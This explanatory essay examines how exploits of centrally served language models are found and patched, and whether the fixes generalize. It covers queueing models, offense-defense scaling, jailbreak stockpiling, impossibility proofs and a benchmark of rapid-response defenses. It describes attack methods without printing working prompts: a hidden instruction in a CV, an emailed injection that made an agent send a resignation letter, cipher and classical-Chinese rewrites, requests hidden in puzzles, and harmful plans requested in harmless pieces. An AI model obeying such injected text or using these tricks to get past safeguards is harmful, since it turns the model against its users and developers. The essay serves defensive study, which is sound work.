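# Finding and fixing exploits in centrally deployed AI models: which side moves faster, and do the fixes generalize?

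## How exploits of a centrally served model are found and fixed

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Most users don't have their own copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs, an arrangement called central deployment, which services such as ChatGPT and Claude use. Because every user gets the same model, a change the developer makes reaches all of them at once, but a trick that works for one user will usually work for the rest.

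An exploit is a repeatable way to make a deployed model do what its developer meant to prevent, and a patch is any change the developer makes to stop a known exploit. For instance, when Amazon researchers got past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its developer Anthropic trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter blocks altered forms of the technique.

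### Why a trained model has flaws that nobody wrote

A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little, so a programmer can't find and change a faulty line of code, as with a bug in ordinary software. Developers teach the model to refuse by giving it examples of requests to turn down and requests to answer, and the model has to extend the pattern to requests that were not among the examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the result as a boundary that training can only approximate. Better data make the boundary more accurate, but the model still answers some harmful requests.

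*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that the first two goals conflict with the third. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that a model learns far more abilities from its raw text than safety training covers, so it may understand a request in a form it was never taught to refuse. The paper tested this explanation by using it to design new jailbreaks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both reasons and adds a third, lack of robustness, which means that small changes to the input tend to change the output.

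Mismatched generalization was still a problem in 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting in classical Chinese among the techniques that got past a commercial filter. The rewriting expressed a familiar harmful intent in a new form.

A jailbreak is an exploit in which the user's own input gets past the safeguards. The best-known early example, "Do Anything Now", was a block of text that people could add to almost any forbidden question they put to OpenAI's ChatGPT. It was a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Definitions of "universal" vary, so different counts of universal jailbreaks may not be comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers what was then the company's strongest broadly released model, counts a technique as universal if it succeeds on many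 prohibited requests without a redesign for each. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), speaking for a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), requires that the technique carry a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model.

In a prompt injection, the hostile text is in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow it. David C explains that models predict the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of it as instructions and the rest as data.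 Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by enforcing that separation, but David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix.

### The life of a flaw

In July 2025 a team at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was red-teaming ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its flaws. The team found two security weaknesses and at first thought them useless because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the resulting chain worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computers the agent could access in that session and to pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the chain immediately and OpenAI fixed it within one business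 day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That is probably near the fast end of the range for fixing exploits, because part of the chain consisted of conventional software bugs, which engineers can correct in code.

Developers also automate the search for exploits. For Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user, OpenAI trained a second model to attack the browser agent. The attacker drafts a prompt injection, a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one injection found this way, which was placed in an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief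 executive.

Outsiders who find a flaw can use it quietly, post it, sell it or report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many jailbreakers post on X because the main reporting programs would require them to stay silent. Quiet use is the worst case for the developer because it then has to notice the exploit in its traffic.

Sangfor Technologies, the Chinese security company whose filter Ming and colleagues studied, uses software that measures how far each conversation lies from everything in the filter's training data. The software groups the outliers and passes any group of 30 or more to human reviewers. This helps detect new harmful subjects, but the company considers automatic detection unreliable for new jailbreak techniques. Its staff gather examples of those from customers, internal exercises, preprints and security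 forums.

Once the staff have confirmed a technique and collected at least 30 examples, a set of AI agents writes about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless samples use the same disguise as the harmful ones, so that the filter does not learn to block, for example, all text in classical Chinese. Sangfor then retrains the filter and redeploys it. Developers also run regression tests, which check that old exploits still fail after a change. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI promises such tests for every jailbreak found in earlier rounds, along with a response team on call around the clock. Attackers then respond, often with a variant, which is a changed form of the exploit that keeps its underlying mechanism.

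### What a developer can change, and how fast

Developers place instructions before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. These are the easiest thing to change, because rewriting them takes no training. But the model receives them through the same channel as the attacker's text, and if it doesn't firmly distinguish the two, it may follow the attacker's instructions instead.

Safety classifiers, such as Sangfor's filter, are separate, smaller models that check inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. Updating that filter by hand took 40 to 90 hours, which in practice meant a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, and the team could handle three or four new threats a month. The automated process takes 16 to 24 hours, about two of them human work. In two months it closed 14 of 15 new threats without a person having to take over. These results come from one company's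 product, and some of the threats were new harmful subjects rather than jailbreaks, but they give a fair idea of how quickly a small classifier can be updated.

Classifiers produce false positives, meaning they block some harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin, and the June 2026 patch made them flag ordinary coding work more often. False positives are less disruptive because a less capable model answers the requests that the classifiers block. Developers can also loosen a patch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update reduced this rerouting on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests.

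A developer can also act against the person using an exploit. OpenAI may monitor a suspicious account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it, restrict what it can access, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI also trained Astra in advance to have a second, more cautious refusal boundary for accounts that look risky, so it only has to switch that boundary on. These measures do little against prompt injection, because the account involved belongs to the victim.

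Retraining the main model is slower and more expensive. OpenAI retrained the Atlas browser agent against newly found injections and sent the new version to all users, but did not say how long the work took. Withdrawing a model can be almost immediate. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 for everyone when US export controls took effect, three days after the launch. Some exploits rely on a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch, and Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks allows a higher rating for these.

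Classifiers, rerouting and bans leave the model itself unchanged, so anyone who gets past them can still exploit it. Retraining changes the model, and OpenAI's tests with the production safeguards off show how large that change can be. On one set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8%, so Sol's users were relying heavily on the safeguards around it. The comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to beat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training, so memorized attacks cannot explain the whole gain.

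Outer layers can add protection if the model's own refusals fail. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers so that one trick is less likely to defeat both. Other measures fall between outer layers and full retraining. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's plan to limit Fable 5's help with building competing models. Without telling users, Anthropic would change the prompt, adjust the model's internal signals, or lightly retrain a small part of it.

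### The case for each side

When a developer patches a centrally served model, the fix protects every user at once, whereas ordinary software stays vulnerable until each user installs the patch. The old exploit stops working even for someone who bought it. Attackers also have to develop their exploits on the developer's own machines. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several tries to hone an attack, and that the failures can show up in the logs. In 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, and OpenAI switched off account bans for the testers. By the end of that work, building a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing.

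The developer can also see things that attackers cannot, such as the model's private reasoning and the exact safety rules, and it has ample computing power. One measured part of the automated red-teaming of Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized AI chip). The developer can also fix many exploits at once. In *Rapid Response* (2024), a classifier learned to block whole classes of jailbreak from a handful of examples. On this view, each attack takes more effort than the last and works for less time.

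The attackers' case starts from their numbers. A developer has to stop every attempt, while the attackers need one success between them. OpenAI scores one of its own tests this way: given a budget of n attacks, the model passes only if all n fail. Suppose a defense stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent. It then has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand attempts and practically none of surviving ten thousand. (Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, which is worse for the defender, but many of them also repeat ideas that have already failed.)

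One successful exploit then spreads as fast as people can copy text, and because the model is centrally deployed, everyone who copies it can try it on the same model. The developer cannot list all the bad inputs, because there are endless ways to rephrase them, and blocking everything similar would drive off honest users. Attackers can also use automation. In February 2026, according to CNAS, UK AISI published a method that refines jailbreaks using only a system's outward responses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Even OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind.

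Both arguments can be right, because the defender's advantages are greatest after it learns of a flaw and the attackers' are greatest before. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often the developer learns of flaws, and on whether a patch also stops variants. If a patch stops only the exact technique, patching quickly helps little, since attackers can change a few details and carry on. A patch that stops the whole family forces them to look for a new mechanism, and there may be far fewer mechanisms than variants.

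### What "leading" could mean

At least five measures could settle who is ahead:

- Time to first break: how long skilled attackers need to find a working exploit in a given system.
- Time to fix: the time from the developer learning of an exploit to a working patch in service.
- Lifetime of an exploit: how long it keeps working. The jailbreak half-life is the time after which a jailbreak has an even chance of having stopped working.
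- Cost of finding an exploit, in labor, computing power and banned accounts.
- Success of variants after a patch: the share of attempts in which changed forms of the exploit still obtain the forbidden output.

Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed over seven hours to break the second. That roughly fortyfold increase probably understates the defenders' progress, since the attackers had also improved. Even so, the team had broken every model it had tested. The time needed also depends on the kind of harm. One model held out for about five hours against requests for help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects.

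Time to fix is counted only from when the developer learns of a flaw, so it can make the developer's record look better than it is. If criminals use an exploit for a year before the developer learns of it, and engineers then fix it in a day, the time to fix is one day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model. This would be useful, but the figures would leave out every flaw that nobody reported.

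OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of Astra had similarly mixed results. Neither the old jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful attack on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Automated searches for new techniques did find further jailbreaks, which OpenAI then patched. The defender was therefore well ahead on the success of variants but still lost on time to first break. However, OpenAI devised the variations itself, and outsiders who varied the attacks differently might have had more success.

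## Models of the race and the software records behind them

### Open exploits as a queue

A little queueing theory shows how discovery and fixing combine. The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose attackers find four new exploits a month in some centrally served model, and each one works for half a month before the developer stops it. On average two exploits are then open, because the average number open equals the discovery rate multiplied by the average lifetime. (Shops work the same way. If 60 customers an hour come in and each stays ten minutes, about ten are inside at any moment.)

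If attackers find exploits independently and at random times, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution around that average. The chance that none is open is then e^-2, or about 13.5%, so at least one attacker has a working exploit more than 86% of the time, even though the average exploit lasts only two weeks.

If the developer cuts the average exploit's lifetime to a quarter of a month, the average number of open exploits falls to one, and no exploit is open about 37% of the time. Halving the discovery rate instead would have the same effect. Raising that share to 95% is far harder. With four discoveries a month, exploits could last only about nine hours on average. If they still lasted half a month, attackers would have to find no more than about one every ten months.

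Time to fix is only the last part of an exploit's lifetime. If an exploit goes unnoticed for 14 days and the developer then takes a day to fix it, cutting the fix to an hour shortens the lifetime by only about 6%. That developer would gain much more from noticing exploits sooner.

The discovery rate depends on how many flaws are left to find. If each patch closes a single exploit and thousands remain, attackers will keep finding four a month. If a patch closes a whole family of exploits, including ones nobody has found yet, the rate should fall. New models and features raise it again. Real discoveries also cluster, because a published technique inspires variants and a new release gives everyone something new to attack. At the same average rate, clustering produces longer quiet spells and more discoveries in the worst weeks than the simple model predicts.

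### A small attacker against a huge defender

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson modeled two sides with very unequal resources searching for flaws in the same software. In his example, a member of the Irish Republican Army wants to break into a British Army computer, and an army security officer wants to find the flaws first. The software has a million bugs, and a tester would find any particular one about once in a billion hours of testing. The attacker has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. The officer has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together provide 10 million hours of testing a year.

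With a million bugs, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so the attacker finds one a year. The officer does 10,000 times as much work and finds 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what its own inputs imply.) The correct figures make the argument stronger. Anderson wrote that the officer would find the attacker's bug after ten years, but at 1% a year, even a 50% chance of finding it would take about 69 years.

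Anderson considered three things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, though an attacker could make up for this with a hundred helpers. Engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but Anderson expected commercial pressure to prevent this. Or one fix could remove many flaws, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) eliminates a type of memory error.

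The last of these is the most promising for language models, which have too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all. If each of the officer's 10,000 fixes also closed 49 related bugs that nobody had found, the officer would cover half of all the bugs in the first year instead of 1%, with no extra testing. In Anderson's example, how widely fixes generalize matters more than almost any realistic increase in effort.

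Anderson's attacker can test a private copy of the software unobserved, whereas someone attacking a centrally served model would have to spend those 1,000 hours where the developer can see them. On the other hand, a popular model has many part-time attackers, and the developer needs to worry about the luckiest of them.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Anderson assumed a huge supply of flaws. In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether real software has that many, or, in his terms, whether its flaws are sparse or dense. Dan Geer, another security specialist, explained that fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but fixing one out of six thousand makes no detectable difference.

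In the mid-2000s, Eric Rescorla looked for signs that security flaws were running out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* If they were, people should find them less and less often in any given release of a program. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for long periods, and concluded that there was no good evidence that finding and fixing flaws made software noticeably safer. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Reports of flaws in its original code became less frequent over several years. The density of flaws may well differ between programs, especially if one developer tries much harder to remove them.

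Rescorla also questioned whether a well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw should report it at all. In ordinary software, the announcement of a fix tells every attacker about the flaw while many machines still lack the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks, unless a criminal finds the same flaw. In that case the criminal exploits it privately for a while, and the public wave of attacks follows anyway. On this reasoning, reporting reduces the expected harm only if

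p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm,

where p is the chance that a criminal finds the flaw too. If the public wave would do 10 units of harm and the private phase 2, p has to exceed 83%.

The calculation looks very different for a centrally served model. If the developer fixes the exploit before the details come out, there is hardly any public wave, so the right-hand side is close to zero and reporting is worthwhile even if rediscovery is unlikely. The patch may still block honest users, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. But Rescorla doubts the value of disclosure mainly because patches spread slowly, and central deployment avoids that delay.

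### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery rates give an indirect estimate of the density of flaws. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Similarly, the fewer flaws there are, the more often two independent searchers should find the same ones.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits relied on zero-days, which are flaws that had no public fix when the collectors obtained them. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the initial discovery. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period,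 and 40% over the full 14 years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery in a different kind of record. They searched more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL for ones that two different parties had reported. Overall, 12.7% had a second finder, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These are corrected figures. The first version of the study gave rates about three points higher for both browsers, partly because Google's automatic testing software had filed many of the Chrome duplicates.

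The two studies are compatible. Herr and colleagues counted people who were reporting flaws to the same developers, often at about the same time. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret stockpile with what became public, and the people who build such stockpiles may look for different flaws with different tools. Low overlap is therefore weaker evidence that flaws are dense than the fish comparison suggests. Ablon and Bogart thought it could mean that flaws are dense, very hard to find, or both.

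I would be wrong to carry these lifetimes over to jailbreaks unchanged.

Software exploits can survive for years because the code around them doesn't change, while AI developers replace whole models every few months. Ablon and Bogart saw a mild form of this turnover in software, where programmers sometimes removed a flaw while rewriting code, without knowing it was there. Secrecy also helps exploits last. Those that the collectors had bought from third parties lasted 1.4 years on average, and jailbreakers share their techniques widely. A jailbreak can be used as soon as somebody finds it, whereas the collectors' exploit writers needed a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

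Whether jailbreaks are sparse or dense depends partly on whether one counts individual texts or the tricks behind them. There may be only a few dozen tricks, but a developer who can patch only individual texts faces Anderson's million bugs.

### The delay that central deployment removes

When a software company releases a patch, its customers still have to install it. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using. Some products are updated too rarely for customers to patch much faster. Researchers at the think tank RAND found that minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems.

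In the queue example, replacing half a month with 87 days would leave a typical machine with 11 or 12 open exploits instead of two. This estimate is rough because it treats the median as an average and leaves out the time before the patch exists.

Attackers have also become quicker to use this delay. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers research by the security company CrowdStrike on flaws with published demonstration code. Attackers exploited 91% of these flaws within 48 hours, and the fastest exploitation began after 35 minutes. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar findings from another company, Rapid7.

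In many cases, attacks start before a patch is available. Google's security researchers track the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025. Central deployment can't remove this part of the problem, because there is no patch yet to deploy.

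A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can make an average negative, so shares are useful too. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 23.4% of the flaws added in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the share at 23.6% in 2024 and about 29% in 2025, so there is no steady trend toward earlier attacks. The median time from publication to known exploitation did fall, from 120 days in 2025 to 80. That is still much longer than CrowdStrike's 48 hours, mainly because VulnCheck also counts old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use.

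For about three-quarters of the flaws on VulnCheck's list, the first known attack came after the flaw was published. The true share is likely lower, since some earlier attacks probably went unnoticed. If the software had been centrally deployed and fixed by the time of publication, most of the attacks that came after publication would have failed. AI developers get the full benefit of this large advantage only when they learn of an exploit privately. When a jailbreaker posts a new technique online without warning, the developer and the attackers learn of it at the same time, and users are exposed until the developer fixes it.

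### What happens as both sides spend more

Anderson's attacker wins because both sides together have explored so little of the software. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what would happen if both sides greatly increased their effort. In their model a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds and fixes D. As long as neither number exceeds N, the attacker can expect to hold

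A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and one discovery each, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws. With five each, the number rises to 2.5. With eight each it is down to 1.6, and with ten each it is zero, because the defender has found everything. More effort on both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

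Anderson's example is at the start of this curve. If both of his searchers worked ten times as hard, the attacker would go from about one usable bug a year to nine. The attacker would peak at 25 with fifty times the effort and have none with a hundred times. The ratio of effort between the two sides stays at ten thousand to one throughout.

The race model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the race. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the argument to organizations with weak security, makes the same assumption explicit by stating that any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. A developer that replaces its language model twice a year is not defending a fixed system. The defender may be well past the halfway point with one model and then have to start again with the next, unless the lessons from the first model also apply to the new one.

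Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If the discoveries overlap more than chance would predict, the defender benefits, because a larger share of what the attacker finds is already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might increase the overlap. This could help AI developers, since attackers and defenders often automate their searches with similar language models, though it would not help against a person with a very unusual idea.

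In early evidence from software, the discovery of flaws has so far grown much faster than their exploitation. Garrity found that 45% more flaws were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while 10% more were newly known to be exploited. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in earlier periods. They had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attacks often come to light late, so the exploitation counts will rise. But they might stay low if, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests, attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit. In that case, removing some of those flaws won't reduce attacks much either.

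Finding flaws helps the defender only if someone fixes them. By mid-2026 Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its AI-assisted search of other people's software, and Garrity could trace only 126 to published entries in the standard catalog of flaws. Anderson anticipated this difficulty in 2001, when he joked that Microsoft would start ignoring the officer's endless bug reports. A developer that searches its own model for exploits can act on what it finds more directly, because the same company finds and fixes the flaws.

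Relative speed can matter more than total effort. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get through several layers of defense before the defender detects them. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an attacker faces ten layers and has an even chance of getting through each one before being detected. About one attack in a thousand then succeeds. If the defender becomes twice as fast, the attacker's chance at each layer falls to a third, and only about one attack in 59,000 succeeds. The defender could then face nearly sixty times as many attacks with about the same number succeeding.

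The gain is this large only if the layers fail independently, so that no single trick defeats several at once. Still, a company that serves its own model has unusual control over the relative speeds of attackers and defenders. It can limit how fast an account sends requests, or lock the account while someone investigates. Attackers can slow down to avoid attention, but then they find fewer exploits.

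### Attackers who save their best jailbreaks

In the models so far, every attacker uses an exploit as soon as it works. A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, considers attackers who wait. Jailbreaking a weak model gets an attacker little useful help, and using the jailbreak may reveal it to the developer. If it might still work on a much more capable model next year, the attacker could do better by saving it.

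The essay's model gives the value of waiting D months, compared with using the jailbreak today, as

2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t).

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, where h is its half-life in months. The second part is how much more a working jailbreak is worth by then, where t is the time AI capabilities take to double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value. If misuse brings in $100 today, it brings in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two.

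The attacker should wait as long as the value is growing faster than the chance of success is shrinking. With a half-life of six months, the chance shrinks at a continuous rate of about 11.6% a month. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, an estimate the essay takes from the evaluation group METR, the value at first grows by about 23% a month. That percentage falls as the total grows, and the two rates are equal after about 4.4 months. In general, the best wait is h/ln 2 − t, where h is the half-life and t is the doubling time, or zero if that is negative. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

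| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | Over 99% | No real gain |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.8 times |

The gain from perfect timing is small for the shorter half-lives. An attacker whose jailbreak has a six-month half-life would gain about 22% on average by waiting, but at a 40% risk of ending up with nothing, and many criminals would rather have the money now. Any other reason for impatience has the same effect as a shorter half-life. If there is also an even chance that the attacker will be arrested or lose interest within six months, the combined half-life is three months and waiting becomes pointless. The five-year case roughly matches the lifetimes Ablon and Bogart found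 for software, but few jailbreaks seem likely to last that long.

The results depend heavily on how value grows with capability. If the value of misuse doubled with each doubling in task length, instead of growing by a fixed amount, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months should wait forever, and anyone else should use it at once. If a slightly better model were no more useful for the intended crime, nobody should wait. METR's figure is about the length of tasks models can complete, and no one knows how closely profits from misuse follow it.

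The smooth decline in the formula is also doubtful. A saved jailbreak is probably most likely to stop working when the developer releases a new model with new safety training, which is the event the attacker is waiting for. OpenAI's tests of Astra, in which neither old jailbreaks nor variations on them produced a working cyberattack, suggest that this risk can be considerable. An attacker can check a saved software exploit on a private copy of the software, but has to send a jailbreak to the developer to check it against a centrally served model. The formula allows only one use, although a careful attacker might use a jailbreak quietly for months and still have it when the better model arrives.

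The essay presents no direct evidence that stockpiles exist, but its author thinks it reasonably likely, by analogy with software exploits, that some well-funded groups have them. The essay also argues, without assuming stockpiles, that many people who could build strong jailbreaks don't bother today because the models can't yet do anything they want, and that they may start when the models improve.

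Either way, the attacks that developers observe would be a biased sample that understates what attackers could do. In the model, attackers use fragile jailbreaks immediately and save the durable ones, so the measured lifetimes of jailbreaks in public use would come mostly from those that attackers expected to lose soon. A developer could then have a good record against every attack it has seen and still be unprepared for the attacks that arrive with its next model. Faster patching also removes the reason to save jailbreaks if it keeps half-lives below about three months, a benefit that the queue example leaves out.

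### Why impossibility proofs don't settle the race

Several researchers have proved, under different assumptions, that no filter or training method can stop every attack. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts. If training makes the bad part rare but doesn't eliminate it, and that part behaves differently enough from the rest, some prompt will bring it out. Longer prompts do so more reliably. The proof doesn't apply to a model with zero probability of bad behavior, but nobody knows how to train one.

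*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the classic result in computer science that no program can decide in general what another program will do. If a model can follow instructions to transform its output in arbitrary ways, such as encrypting it, then no filter can always tell whether the output has a forbidden meaning. The paper also points out that an attacker can ask for a harmful plan in pieces that are each harmless alone, so a filter that judges one piece at a time has no reason to block any of them.

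*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show how a prompt can evade a filter that has less computing power than the model it protects. An attacker hides a request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. The filter therefore cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. This matters for safety classifiers because developers make them small to save money. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it assumes that the model will solve the puzzle and then obey the hidden request. The result does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, but such a filter would cost more to run.

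All three proofs show that successful attacks exist, but not how hard it is to find one in a real product, where the attacker doesn't know the model's weights and may lose an account every few attempts. Similarly, an attacker can guess any password by trying every combination, but a long password is still far safer than a short one. A developer can also block strange inputs altogether. Refusing encrypted puzzles, for example, would affect few chatbot users, though the attacker could then look for a less conspicuous disguise.

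The proofs apply equally to both models that Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute compared, but the second took about forty times as long to break.

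## Experiments in which the defender learns from known attacks

In Anderson's army example, the officer gained far more from fixes that also closed related bugs than from any realistic amount of extra testing. Researchers can measure whether fixes to AI models also block related attacks by adapting a defense to a few known jailbreaks and then testing it on new ones. Protection ranges from near-complete to almost none, depending on the kind of fix and how much the new jailbreaks differ from the known ones.

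### One example of each strategy

*Rapid Response*, published in November 2024, introduced RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that uses six attack strategies. The researchers applied each strategy to 100 harmful requests to produce known jailbreaks, and to 100 different requests to test whether a defense could block the same strategy again. They also applied a changed version of each strategy, which the defense had not seen before, to a further 100 requests.

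| Attack strategy | What the unseen version changed |
|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the request until it works | Adds misspellings, stray characters and translated words |
| Hiding the request inside a harmless-looking task | Uses a different kind of task |
| Asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Adds another instruction that pushes toward an answer |
| Many invented examples of a model complying | Adds more examples |
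| Gradual escalation over a conversation | Encodes the user's messages |
| Ciphers | Uses a different code |

The targets were GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, and two small models that anyone could download, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model had a safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, that checked only the user's input.

One jailbreak is very little to learn from, so the researchers had another language model imitate it. This model summarized the jailbreak's strategy and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Many of the imitations were poor, and at least one was a request for something harmless. Sangfor's commercial process uses the same idea.

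The benchmark compared five defenses that learn from the known jailbreaks and the imitations:

- Fine-tuning the classifier, which means training it a little further, on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Pattern-matching rules. A language model writes a rule for each jailbreak, and the system blocks any input that matches one.
- A simple statistical classifier that works on a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning.
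- Showing Llama Guard 2 the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it judges a prompt.
- Adding a reminder after the user's prompt that encourages the main model to consider the request carefully.

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the changed versions. An attacker with a supply of changed versions that worked before fine-tuning would now need around 16 tries to get one through, if the tries were independent. An automated attacker could easily make that many, but a developer that watches its accounts might notice 15 blocked attempts in a row. The factor of 240 is imprecise because it is based on only a handful of successful attacks, with 100 requests per strategy.

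The pattern-matching rules also did well on the original strategies, with a reduction of more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the changed versions. This is expected, because a rule matches particular strings, and an attacker who misspells a word or picks a different cover story may remove the string while keeping the trick. Llama Guard 2 is a language model, so it already captures some of a text's meaning, and fine-tuning can train it to recognize the trick in other wordings.

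The imitations were essential. When the researchers replaced them with repeated copies of the known jailbreak, keeping the amount of training data the same, attacks on the fine-tuned classifier succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with the full set of imitations. The imitations helped the rules much less, only about halving the success rate of attacks against them. Using the strongest imitator instead of the weakest cut the success rate against the fine-tuned classifier by a further 40% or so.

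All five defenses blocked more harmless requests than before when the researchers tested them on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT from which they had filtered inappropriate material. Fine-tuning caused only a minimal increase, partly because the researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate steady. But they had also trained the classifier on harmless WildChat requests, so it might do worse on traffic that looks different.

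WildChat probably contains few messages in cipher, so a classifier could learn to block everything that looks encoded with little effect on its score in this test. Sangfor's disguised harmless samples are meant to prevent this shortcut. Some of the 15-fold cut may come from such shortcuts, which would be fine for a general chatbot but annoying for users who work with encoded text.

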